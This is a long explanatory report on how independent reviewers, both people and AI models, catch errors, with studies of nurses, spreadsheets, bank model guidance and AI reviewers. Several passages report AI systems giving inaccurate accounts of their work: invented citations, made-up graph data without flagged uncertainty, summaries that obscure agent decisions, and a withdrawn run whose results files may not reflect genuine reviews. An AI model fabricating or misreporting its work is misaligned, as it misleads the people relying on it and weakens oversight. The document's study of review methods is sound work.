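| A buyer from purchasing works out the due dates from the contracts | No | No | Same contracts, own reading | No |

Reviewers can be more or less independent. The colleague who runs the tool again had no part in the original work and has no stake in the result, but will still get "30 days". The buyer is the most independent, but would still reach the wrong answer if the contract file lacked a letter that changed the terms.

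### Checking an answer and working it out again

A reviewer who can see the answer while checking it looks for "30 days" in the contract and, having found it, may skim the words after it. In re-performance, the same reviewer works out the due date without seeing the answer and may well catch the clause.

Re-performance takes longer, and some checks don't need it. If a reviewer looks up a cited paper and can't find it, having read the citation first won't change that finding. Checking with the answer in view works well when the reviewer has something definite to compare it with, but badly when the reviewer has to interpret the evidence, because the first answer suggests an interpretation. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had this difficulty when they judged whether a citation supported the AI assistant's answer.

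### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 40% of the errors in a batch of work. If a miss by one of them has no connection with a miss by the other, both miss

0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

of the errors. But two reviewers usually have some habits and gaps in common, and some errors are hard for anyone to see. The correlation between their misses, *ρ*, measures this. At 0, a miss by one reviewer is no guide to whether the other will miss the same error. At 1, they miss exactly the same errors. If each reviewer misses a share *m*, the share that both miss is

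*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

The second term is the covariance of the two misses, which is how much more often they coincide than they would by chance. With *m* = 0.4 and *ρ* = 0.5, the result is

0.16 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 28%

Subtracting the formula from *m* gives the share of errors that the second reviewer finds and the first did not:

*m*(1 − *m*)(1 − *ρ*)

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Extra errors the second reviewer finds, per 100 |
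|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 24 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 18 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 12 |
| 0.75 | 34% | 6 |
| 1 | 40% | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves what the company gets from its second reviewer, who costs just as much. It can make sense to choose a weaker reviewer with a different background. Someone who misses 60% of errors, but whose misses have nothing to do with the first reviewer's, leaves

0.4 × 0.6 = 24%

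of the errors unfound, which is better than the 28% left by a more skilled colleague with similar blind spots.

These figures are averages over all the errors in a batch. They don't apply to an error that neither reviewer can recognise, which both will miss every time.

### Double-checking medicines

For decades, children's hospitals have had two nurses check medicines. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, tested whether this works. Observers watched 298 nurses in one children's hospital give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and noted how each second check took place. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

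The hospital required a second check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses nearly always did one. But only 36 of these doses (1.0%) were checked independently. For 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other. For example, a nurse might read out the dose before the colleague has calculated it.

These required checks made no clear difference. The odds of an error were 11% lower when a double-check was completed than when one was not, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Almost all the checks were primed, so the result is evidence about primed checks. The 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether independent checks work better.

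Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital did not require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses, and the errors were potentially less serious. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check has a particular doubt, so both nurses think about it. But nurses who ask for optional checks may also be more careful in general, in which case some of the difference is due to their care and not to the check.

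Other research on double-checking has the same gap. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies in that review either didn't define an independent check or didn't examine whether nurses did one. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* points out that a record of a completed check doesn't establish that the second nurse checked independently.

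Observation on the wards helps explain why so few checks are independent. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* found that primed checks had developed as a practical way to get the two signatures required by hospital policy. Nurses were short of colleagues and time, and some thought a full second check of a familiar medicine was pointless; one said of a dose unchanged for three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

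That is a sensible way to save time if the dose was right on Wednesday. If it was wrong, each later check repeats the first nurse's mistake and adds another signature. An accounts department can develop the same habit with a supplier whose terms somebody approved last year.

Staff may also skip most of the steps in a check. In a hospital simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants spotted or avoided a median of six of eight planted errors and hazards, but completed a median of only one of the seven double-check steps. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% did. Fewer than 30% did any of the others.

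### Inspecting spreadsheets

Spreadsheets are a closer match to the accounts department, because a wrong formula usually produces an ordinary-looking number. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, reports that people who build spreadsheets make errors in 2% to 5% of formulas. Panko found no evidence that the common practice of having colleagues check whether the figures seem reasonable removes many errors, or even that it catches the most serious ones. Testing the spreadsheet with sample figures doesn't solve the problem either, because often nobody has another way to know the right result.

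Panko recommends that reviewers read every formula, as programmers do when they inspect code. In an earlier test of this method, reported in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors, and the groups had found 83% by the end.

In the meetings, the groups only combined the errors their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found alone. A company could therefore have reviewers write down their findings separately and merge the lists without holding a meeting. The students were also overconfident when they worked alone, so a reviewer's feeling of having found everything is a poor reason to stop at one reviewer.

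Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, got a similar result without any meetings. They gave a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors to 34 accounting and finance students and 13 professionals. The students corrected 58% of the errors on average. Bishop and McDaid then took every possible group of three students and counted the errors that at least one of the three had corrected, which averaged 81%.

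In both experiments, three people did much better than one but worse than they would have done if their misses had been independent. Panko's 2007 paper also cites Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment with program code, which shows the same pattern.

| Experiment | One person | Three people | Three people, if their misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panko, spreadsheet | 63% | 83% | 95% |
| Bishop and McDaid, spreadsheet | 58% | 81% | 93% |
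| Johnson and Tjahjono, program code | 23% | 44% | 54% |

The last column is one minus the cube of the share that one person misses. For Panko's students it is

1 − 0.37^3 ≈ 95%

Reviewers don't have to influence each other for their misses to coincide. It is enough that some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that four of Panko's eight errors had been easy, so that each student missed them 4% of the time, and the other four hard, so that each student missed them 70% of the time. One student would then miss 37% on average, and the share that all three miss would be

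(0.04^3 + 0.70^3) / 2 ≈ 17%

Both figures match the experiment. The split is invented, and others would fit too, but this one gives a correlation of about 0.47 between any two students, so the 0.5 assumed in the earlier example is not especially pessimistic.

A shared opinion about what matters can have the same effect. In Bishop and McDaid's experiment, students corrected only 11% of the spelling mistakes and similar clerical errors, and professionals only 17%. Most of the professionals thought such errors were irrelevant, and adding more people with that opinion would not have helped much. In an earlier experiment with a similar spreadsheet, the instructions mentioned possible spelling errors, and students found 66% of the clerical errors.

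Experience helped overall, and the professionals corrected 72% of all the errors. But one formula tested whether spending exceeded 7,000 when the limit stated on the sheet was 70,000, and only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals looked at that cell exactly twice, and those who corrected it spent 12 to 14 seconds on each visit. None of them corrected it on the second visit, so a second look by the same person added nothing here, though this evidence comes from only thirteen people and one formula.

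Another formula took a figure from the wrong cell of a different sheet. Five of the 13 professionals corrected it, while six noticed the error but replaced the formula with another wrong one. A second person should therefore check any corrections to the contract tool's entries.

Results at work may well be worse than in these experiments. The participants knew they were looking for errors, and the spreadsheets contained plenty of them. Errors are rarer in ordinary work, and people miss a larger share when errors are rare. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) estimates that one person inspecting program code finds 20% to 40% of the errors, while teams typically find 60% to 80%.

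### Who found the errors in AI-assisted work

In three recent cases directly involving AI tools, people had looked at the work before anyone recognised the errors, and someone found each error only by comparing the output with an outside source.

#### The Deloitte report

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules for people on unemployment benefits. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) calls this an independent assurance review. Deloitte was independent of the department's system, but someone independent of Deloitte also needed to check the report, or at least its references.

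The department published the report on 14 August 2025, according to a statement quoted by the news site Region. The report cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, Fortune (2025) reported. Deloitte admitted using AI to write the report and agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee, according to Accounting Times.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors in Deloitte's report, including more than a dozen made-up items attributed to his own colleagues. The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI* adds that he also found a judge's misspelled name and advice that didn't fit the research cited for it. Neither Deloitte nor the department that published the report had caught the false references.

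Rudge could see the first answer, but he could also check it against his own knowledge of what his colleagues had written. He had no part in the report and nothing to lose by criticising it. However, a department can't count on such a reader turning up. Someone who didn't know the field would have discovered that papers were missing by trying to open each reference, but probably wouldn't have noticed the advice that contradicted its sources.

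A corrected version, dated 26 September, appeared on 3 October. DEWR replaced it on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections". The first round of corrections therefore seems to have left some errors, even though everyone involved knew by then that the references needed checking.

#### Invented citations at NeurIPS

An analysis of the papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning research conferences, found more than 100 invented citations in 53 of them. The papers' authors and several peer reviewers had missed every one, according to Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*.

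The analysis can't show what share of invented citations peer reviewers miss, because it doesn't count those that a reviewer noticed and that were then removed or led the conference to reject the paper. But the 53 papers show that several expert readers can all miss the same false reference. Reviewers concentrate on whether a paper's methods and results are sound, and most probably don't look up its references. Adding reviewers won't catch more false citations if they all skip the reference list.

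#### The missing term

Bhave and colleagues describe a subtler error from their own work at Idaho National Laboratory. They develop TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel, moves through materials. Developers test such programs by comparing their results with published experiments. In one case, the team had Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, build the comparison from a paper on tritium in a lithium ceramic. The paper included the measurements and a mathematical model of them.

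Radiation damages the ceramic, and the damaged spots trap tritium. Heat repairs the damage and releases the tritium. The paper was ambiguous about the term for this release in one equation, and the agent left the term out, so the simulation overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. Automated checks alone did not catch the omission. According to Bhave and colleagues, finding it took extensive testing and adversarial human review, in which the reviewer tries to show that the work is wrong.

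Re-performance might have missed this error. A colleague who rebuilt the model from the same paper, without seeing the agent's version, could easily have left out the same term, because they would still have relied on the paper. Finding the error required knowledge from outside the paper, such as how tritium should behave when the ceramic heats up.

In their other test case, Bhave and colleagues asked an agent, OpenAI's Codex, to read the data points off a published graph. It skipped some points and made up others, without flagging any uncertainty. The remedy here was re-performance by the researchers, who ended up reading the graph by hand. This could give the right numbers because the graph itself was correct.

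The laboratory keeps a record of everything its agents do, which a reviewer can consult. It also had AI write readable summaries of these records, but the summaries shortened or obscured some of the agent's decisions. A reviewer who reads only the summary relies on the producer's account and, like a nurse who hears the dose before checking it, does not meet the definition of independence.

These are the developers' own accounts of two test cases, and they don't show how many errors the reviewers missed. But they describe the errors in enough detail to explain why the automated checks were insufficient. The laboratory's quality rules, which follow a standard for the nuclear industry, require someone other than the author to verify the software, and that reviewer must be human.

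### Effective challenge in banks

An independent reviewer who finds an error may still be unable to get it corrected. US bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for review that can bring about change. They apply it to the models banks use, such as those that estimate how likely a borrower is to default.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve described effective challenge as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. It said effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". A reviewer whose bonus depends on the model's launch lacks the right incentives. One who doesn't understand the model lacks competence, and a junior employee whom managers can ignore lacks influence.

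The regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the other documents they withdrew at the same time, including their 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but rewords it. Reviewers now need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about changes.

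The four questions about independence cover only part of what makes a review effective. The buyer from purchasing does well on all four and knows how payment terms work, but the early payments will continue if the buyer can't get the accounts department to stop the tool.

According to the new guidance, the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. A separate review department that reads the developers' summary and signs it would therefore add little. The guidance also recommends comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes, which helps when a supplier won't disclose how its product works. In the contract example, the company could compare the tool's due dates with those on suppliers' invoices.

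Regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the revised guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes rule-based software that isn't based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

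Neither the contract tool nor a rule-based program like the one at the Department of Veterans Affairs would therefore fall under it. A bank that uses such tools must decide for itself how to review them, though the regulators expect it to use its general risk management as a guide. In July 2026 the regulators were planning to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

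Effective challenge is a sensible description of what a reviewer needs, but the guidance doesn't measure how many errors such challenge catches, so the evidence for independence still has to come from studies like those of nurses and spreadsheets.

### Does review use up the time saved?

If people fully re-perform the work of an AI tool, a company has little reason to buy the tool. Redoing 1,000 contracts a month at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, as much as doing the work by hand, and the company also pays for the tool.

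Let *T* be the time that a person needs for one contract, *a* the staff time it takes with the tool, and *f* the share of contracts that somebody redoes. The average time saved per contract is

*T*(1 − *f*) − *a*

With *T* = 15 minutes and *a* = 1 minute, redoing every contract loses one minute per contract. Redoing one in ten saves an average of 12.5 minutes per contract, or about 208 hours a month. The saving would disappear if the company redid 93% of the contracts.

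Figures from real work are scarcer. Bhave and colleagues report that a developer who hardly knew the physics finished a test case in about six hours with the agent, while a comparable one had once taken an experienced developer four to five days. At eight hours a day, the saving is 26 to 34 hours. Much of it should remain even if review takes longer, especially since the laboratory required an independent review anyway. But Bhave and colleagues warn that the comparison was not controlled, and the developer was new to the subject, so the reviewer may have had more errors to catch.

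They also found that review became harder, because the agents produced a lot of material quickly and tended to make it more complicated than necessary. The laboratory tries to limit this burden before a reviewer gets involved. Automatic checks reject work that fails its tests or lacks a record of how the AI contributed, and the laboratory treats code that adds bulk without a benefit as a defect.

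A reviewer can't keep up just by working longer hours. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* recommends limiting each person's inspection to about an hour, because people can't stay vigilant for much longer. A clerk who has to read contracts all day will probably be skimming by the afternoon, so the company may not get the full review it is paying for.

Less demanding checks can also take a lot of time for little benefit. In the hospital that Westbrook and colleagues observed, double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. At that rate, the hospital's required primed checks took about 350 hours during the study, with no clear reduction in errors. Nurses might have used the time better on fewer checks that were truly independent, though the study could not test this.

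How much to review depends on the kind of error and the harm it does. Checking a sample can be enough for a systematic error such as the misread clause, because finding one instance leads reviewers to the rest. Sampling works poorly for random errors that each do serious harm, because checking one patient's dose does not protect the next patient. For such work, people may have to check every case, even if the tool then saves little or no time.

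A complete check can be quick when the standard is definite. If a report has 150 references and opening each one takes three minutes, the whole list takes seven and a half hours, which is a small expense on a contract worth A$440,000. Judging whether each source supports the claim it is cited for would take much longer, so a reviewer might do that only for the sources that the main recommendations depend on.

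Software can take over some of the routine checking, but older programs found few of the errors that people found. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) tested two programs that flag suspicious cells against human inspectors on 44 spreadsheets, and the programs did very poorly. The programs looked for unusual patterns in the formulas, but as Panko had pointed out, a forgotten cost leaves no such pattern, and a formula that uses the wrong method can look normal.

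## Independent review by AI systems

Unlike those older programs, a language model can read a contract and work out the payment terms itself. A second reading costs little, so a company could have an AI system review all 1,000 contracts each month and leave only the doubtful ones to its staff. But the same tool will probably enter "30 days" again, so the company has to decide what to change for the second reading.

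An independent AI review can start in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the work. It can also use a different model or give the reviewer different information. Which of these helps depends on why the first answer was wrong.

Suppose the tool wrongly enters "30 days" because a summary from an earlier session contains that figure. A fresh session starts without the summary, so the same model may read the clause correctly. If the model misreads the clause because of its training, a fresh session will repeat the mistake, but a model from another company may read it correctly. If the contract file lacks a letter that changed the terms, the error can be found only with other information, such as the due date on the supplier's invoice.

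### Errors in a model's own answer

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models overlook an error because it is in their own answer. Tsui presented the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continued. A model that corrects the error in the first case but not in the second has the necessary knowledge and doesn't use it. Tsui calls this the *self-correction blind spot* and measures it as

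1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is the user's but only 21% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.21/0.60 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models.

None of the 14 was a reasoning model. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had a small blind spot or none. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. People write and prefer polished answers, so the training data for ordinary models contains very few examples in which a writer makes a mistake and then corrects it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

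Tsui inserted these errors on purpose. In a separate test, Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as if they came from outside. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving work to a fresh session may therefore expose some of a model's natural errors but leave most in place. However, Tsui didn't ask the models to look for errors in these tests, and an explicit request for a review might work better.

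### A fresh session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 artefacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days. The same model then reviewed each artefact three times under each of four conditions.

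Song scored the reviews by *F1*, which combines *precision*, the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and *recall*, the share of the planted errors that the reviewer finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer reports four problems in a document with five planted errors, and one of the four matches a planted error. Precision is 25%, recall is 20%, and F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 0.20 / 0.45, or about 22%. A reviewer who flags every line will have high recall but poor precision, so F1 will be low.

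| Review | What the model could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The artefact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The artefact and the user's original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

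The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons), but not significantly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). The single review found slightly more of the planted errors, but its F1 was lower because it raised more false alarms. These results give a company that worries mainly about missed errors little reason to prefer a fresh session for its first review.

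Even the clear result has weaknesses. In the script, the second request in the same session asked the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, so it may have left out errors it had already reported. The model answered mostly in English in fresh sessions and in Korean in the others, and Song's scoring program compared the findings with Korean descriptions of the errors. The advantage varied from 18.5 points in the first run to zero in the third.

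### The run that Song withdrew

These results are from the second version of the preprint. In the first, Song reported that the fresh session beat all the other conditions. While reusing the records for a second experiment, Song found a problem with the third run of single same-session reviews. The script that wrote the result files already contained 92% of the run's findings, word for word.

An AI session had run the reviews and copied the findings into files without keeping the original output. Song could not tell whether the script contained genuine findings or text that no reviewer had produced, and withdrew the run.

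That run had an F1 of 19.4%, compared with 25.7% and 28.6% for the other two, which made the fresh session look better by comparison. The fresh session significantly outperforms all three other conditions when the run is included, but only a second review in the same session when it is excluded. Song narrowed the claims accordingly and describes the same model's other runs as "unverified rather than known to be clean".

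The files had looked like any other results. Comparing the findings with the script revealed the problem, but a reader of the preprint could not have made that comparison. Song used Claude Code to help with the audit, so an AI system can assist with this kind of check if it has access to the records.

AI reviewers in fresh sessions had also checked the first version before publication. One found 15 errors, including figures in the abstract that didn't match the tables. A later session found that the earlier review had missed false or incorrect author names in seven of the 15 references. The published version still said that the same ranking held in all three runs, although the fresh session had come first in only one. It also credited Tsui with figures that Song later could not find in Tsui's paper. A reviewer needed the results of each run and the cited paper to catch these errors.

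### A different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes the second experiment, which added reviews of the same 30 artefacts by three outside models: GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. Both experiments are reported in single-author preprints that have not been peer-reviewed.

In the main comparison, one fresh-session review by Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and one review by GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found

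56 + 64 − 35 = 85

errors, or 56.7%. Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together found only 64, or 42.7%. The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.006).

This result may reflect GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than a benefit of mixing models, because GPT-5.4 found as many errors in one review as Claude did in two. Song therefore compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, using the 29 artefacts for which every review had worked. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.184).

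The models seem to have missed somewhat different errors. On average, two Claude sessions both found 52% of the errors that either found, while Claude and GPT-5.4 both found 46%. Claude did better on code, and all three outside models did better on the tutorials. But Claude and GPT-5.4 still missed many of the same errors, so together they found 57% of the total instead of the roughly 64% expected if their misses had been unrelated. Under the two-reviewer formula, their misses had a correlation of about 0.3. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total found to only 58%.

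The 56.7% figure also comes from one of the better combinations of runs. Other mixed pairs found as little as 44.7%, which is still more than the 30.0% to 42.7% found by pairs of Claude runs. When Song repeated the comparison on another team's published data, with models from early 2024, mixing models raised the share of errors found by only 0.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2.

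A different model also raises false alarms of its own. About 9% of the outside models' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in the models' knowledge, and most of these flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent. Someone who trusts such a review could change a sentence that was right.

Song's evidence for withholding information is weaker. Two of the outside models scored 2 to 3 points higher when they did not see the user's original request, and GPT-5.4 scored about the same. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the size of some depends on how one counts failed sessions.

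### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes on a much larger scale. They compared the answers that 71 models on one public leaderboard gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Models that picked among the wrong options at random would have agreed a third of the time.

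Models from the same company tended to agree more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Buying the reviewer from a second supplier therefore doesn't guarantee a different model.

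Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong option attracts people as well. The comparison includes no human test-takers. The 60% applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the share of all errors that a second model would miss.

Shared mistakes matter most when one model marks another's work without an answer key. If both models would give the same wrong answer, the marker accepts it. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that this inflated the scores of models less accurate than the marker.

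Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same difficulty. They measured how similar two models' answers are beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The adjustment is needed because two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. Nine models then judged other models' free-text answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

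Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes grew more similar as models became more capable. A company that replaces both its tool and its reviewer with the best models available may get fewer errors from each, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be ones that both miss.

An AI reviewer built differently may still repeat the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested language models and another type of AI judge against human raters. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. The judges might have been trained similarly, or the raters might have followed unwritten conventions, and the data can't separate these explanations.

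### Checking extracted data

A reviewer can fail badly even when it had no part in the work and can read the source. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check information that a person had taken from ten documents for a *scoping review*, a survey of the research on a broad topic. The model received both the documents and the finished entries.

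The researchers then planted errors in the entries and asked the model again, telling it to compare the entries carefully with the documents. It caught 2 of the 39 errors. It confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates as correct and missed every swap of whole rows or columns. It also gave page numbers for two sentences that did not come from the documents, and readers tend to take a page number as a sign that someone has looked at the page.

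In another part of the study, the same model extracted information from the ten documents without seeing the person's entries. It got all ten publication dates right with both methods the researchers tried. So it could read the dates, but usually failed to notice a wrong one when shown the entry first.

This is a good reason to try re-performance with AI reviewers, although the two tasks also differed in other ways. The model extracted data from one document at a time but checked documents in batches of five, comparing several kinds of entry at once. Re-performance would also have been useless for harder items, such as the strengths and weaknesses of a policy, because the model missed most of what the person had found. Stewart-Evans and colleagues tested a single model in autumn 2024, and newer models may do much better.

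### Points that human reviewers had not raised

AI reviewers can also notice things that experts missed. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Of the AI systems' criticisms, 26% were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 81.8% of these to be correct.

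The AI reviewers probably had an advantage partly because they could open the supplementary files and program code, which human reviewers often skip when they are short of time. For example, one AI reviewer reported that a program passed its data to a solver without checking whether the calculation was stable, and that the code crashed on a test case.

But the AI reviewers were also wrong more often than the best human reviewer of each paper, with 82% to 86% of their points correct compared with 92%. Two AI reviewers raised the same criticism in about 21% of comparisons, while two human reviewers did so in 3%. Together, the three AI reviewers covered only 46% of the points the human reviewers raised, though each AI reviewer was limited to five points. A journal that replaced its human reviewers with three AI systems could therefore lose many useful criticisms.

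The criticisms in that study ranged from factual mistakes to suggestions for improvement, so they can't show what share of a paper's errors an AI reviewer finds. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested somewhat newer models, the latest in June 2026.

| System | Errors found, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
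| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink, a paid review service | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3, a paid review service | 30 | 125 |

Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors, but all the systems together found 93. This fits Song's finding that a second model adds more than a second session. As in Song's experiment, one strong model found most of the errors.

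All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system noted that it was missing. Giving the reviewer a list of what each paper must contain might help, but Litvak did not test this.

A reader would also have to sort through many other comments. GPT-5.5 made about 51 per paper, of which about seven identified planted errors. The rest may have been false alarms or real faults in the original papers, and Litvak did not check which. An AI system decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of those decisions. No people reviewed the same altered papers, so the test can't show whether an expert would do better or worse.

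### Using AI review on the contracts

For the contracts, the evidence favours having a capable model from another developer work out the terms again from the contract, without seeing the first answer or the first tool's summaries. An ordinary program can then compare the two sets of entries, so no model has to judge whether "30 days" looks right.

Suppose the second model reads the end-of-month clause correctly but misreads 1% of the other 980 contracts at random. The program will report about 30 differences a month, made up of the 20 wrong entries and ten false alarms. A person who spends 15 minutes on each can settle them in seven and a half hours, whereas redoing all the contracts would take 250 hours. Since 20 of the 30 differences will involve the same wording, the cause should be easy to see in the first month.

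If the second model misreads the clause too, the program will report only the ten false alarms. The 20 wrong entries will look more reliable because two models agree on them. People should therefore still redo a few contracts with each wording, including some on which the models agree.

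## Measuring how much a review misses

Suppose a reviewer redoes a few of the contracts on which both models agree and finds nothing wrong. Either the entries are correct, or the reviewer can't recognise their errors. The strength of the evidence that the entries are correct depends on the reviewer's *detection rate*, the share of wrong entries that the reviewer recognises when looking at them.

A manager might initially think there is a 50% chance that the tool misreads some clause in 2% of the contracts. A reviewer then compares 50 random entries with the contracts and finds no errors. If the reviewer would recognise every wrong entry, the manager can lower the estimate from 50% to 27%. If the reviewer would recognise only 40% of wrong entries, the manager can lower the estimate to 40%. If the reviewer can't recognise this kind of error at all, the estimate should stay at 50%.

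### How long sampling takes to find an error

With *p* again as the share of wrong entries, *d* as the detection rate and *n* as the number of entries compared, the chance of at least one catch is

1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*

The table shows this for the contract company, where 2% of entries are wrong and a reviewer compares 50 a month. The average wait in months is one divided by the monthly chance, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six.

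| Detection rate (*d*) | Chance of a catch each month | Average wait | Chance that the error survives six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 1.6 months | 0.2% |
| 70% | 51% | 2.0 months | 1.5% |
| 40% | 33% | 3.0 months | 9% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 10.5 months | 55% |
| 0% | 0% | No limit | 100% |

A larger sample can make up for a weak reviewer. Someone who recognises 40% of the errors would have to compare 126 entries a month to match the 64% of a perfect reviewer. An average detection rate doesn't show whether some reviewers never recognise the error. If half of the possible clerks recognise 80% of the misread clauses and the other half recognise none, the average is 40%, as in the third row. But if one of these clerks, picked at random, does the reviews for six months, the chance that the error survives is about 50%, not 9%. The company therefore needs a detection rate for each kind of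 error and, if possible, for each reviewer.

### What a clean sample proves

Statisticians use a *rule of three* for samples without any errors. If a perfect reviewer finds nothing wrong in *n* random entries, the error rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For a reviewer with detection rate *d*, the limit rises to

3 / (*nd*)

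If a perfect reviewer checks 50 entries and finds no errors, this shows only that fewer than 6% of all entries are wrong. That limit is three times the rate of the misread clause. If the reviewer catches only 40% of errors, the limit rises to 15%, or 150 wrong entries a month. To show that the rate is below 2%, the company would need the perfect reviewer to find no errors in 150 entries, or the weaker one to find none in 375.

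The company can combine clean samples from several months only while the tool stays the same. If the supplier updates the model in June, the entries from May are no longer evidence of how it reads contracts.

### Sampling by type of case

The handover test covered all ten versions of the payment sentence by taking two contracts with each, and monthly sampling can do the same. If the reviewer takes five contracts with each version, five of the 50 have the end-of-month clause, instead of one on average. A reviewer who recognises 40% of the errors will catch at least one of the five with probability

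1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 92%

compared with 33% for the random sample. The 92% is too high for someone who tends to skim past the same words every time.

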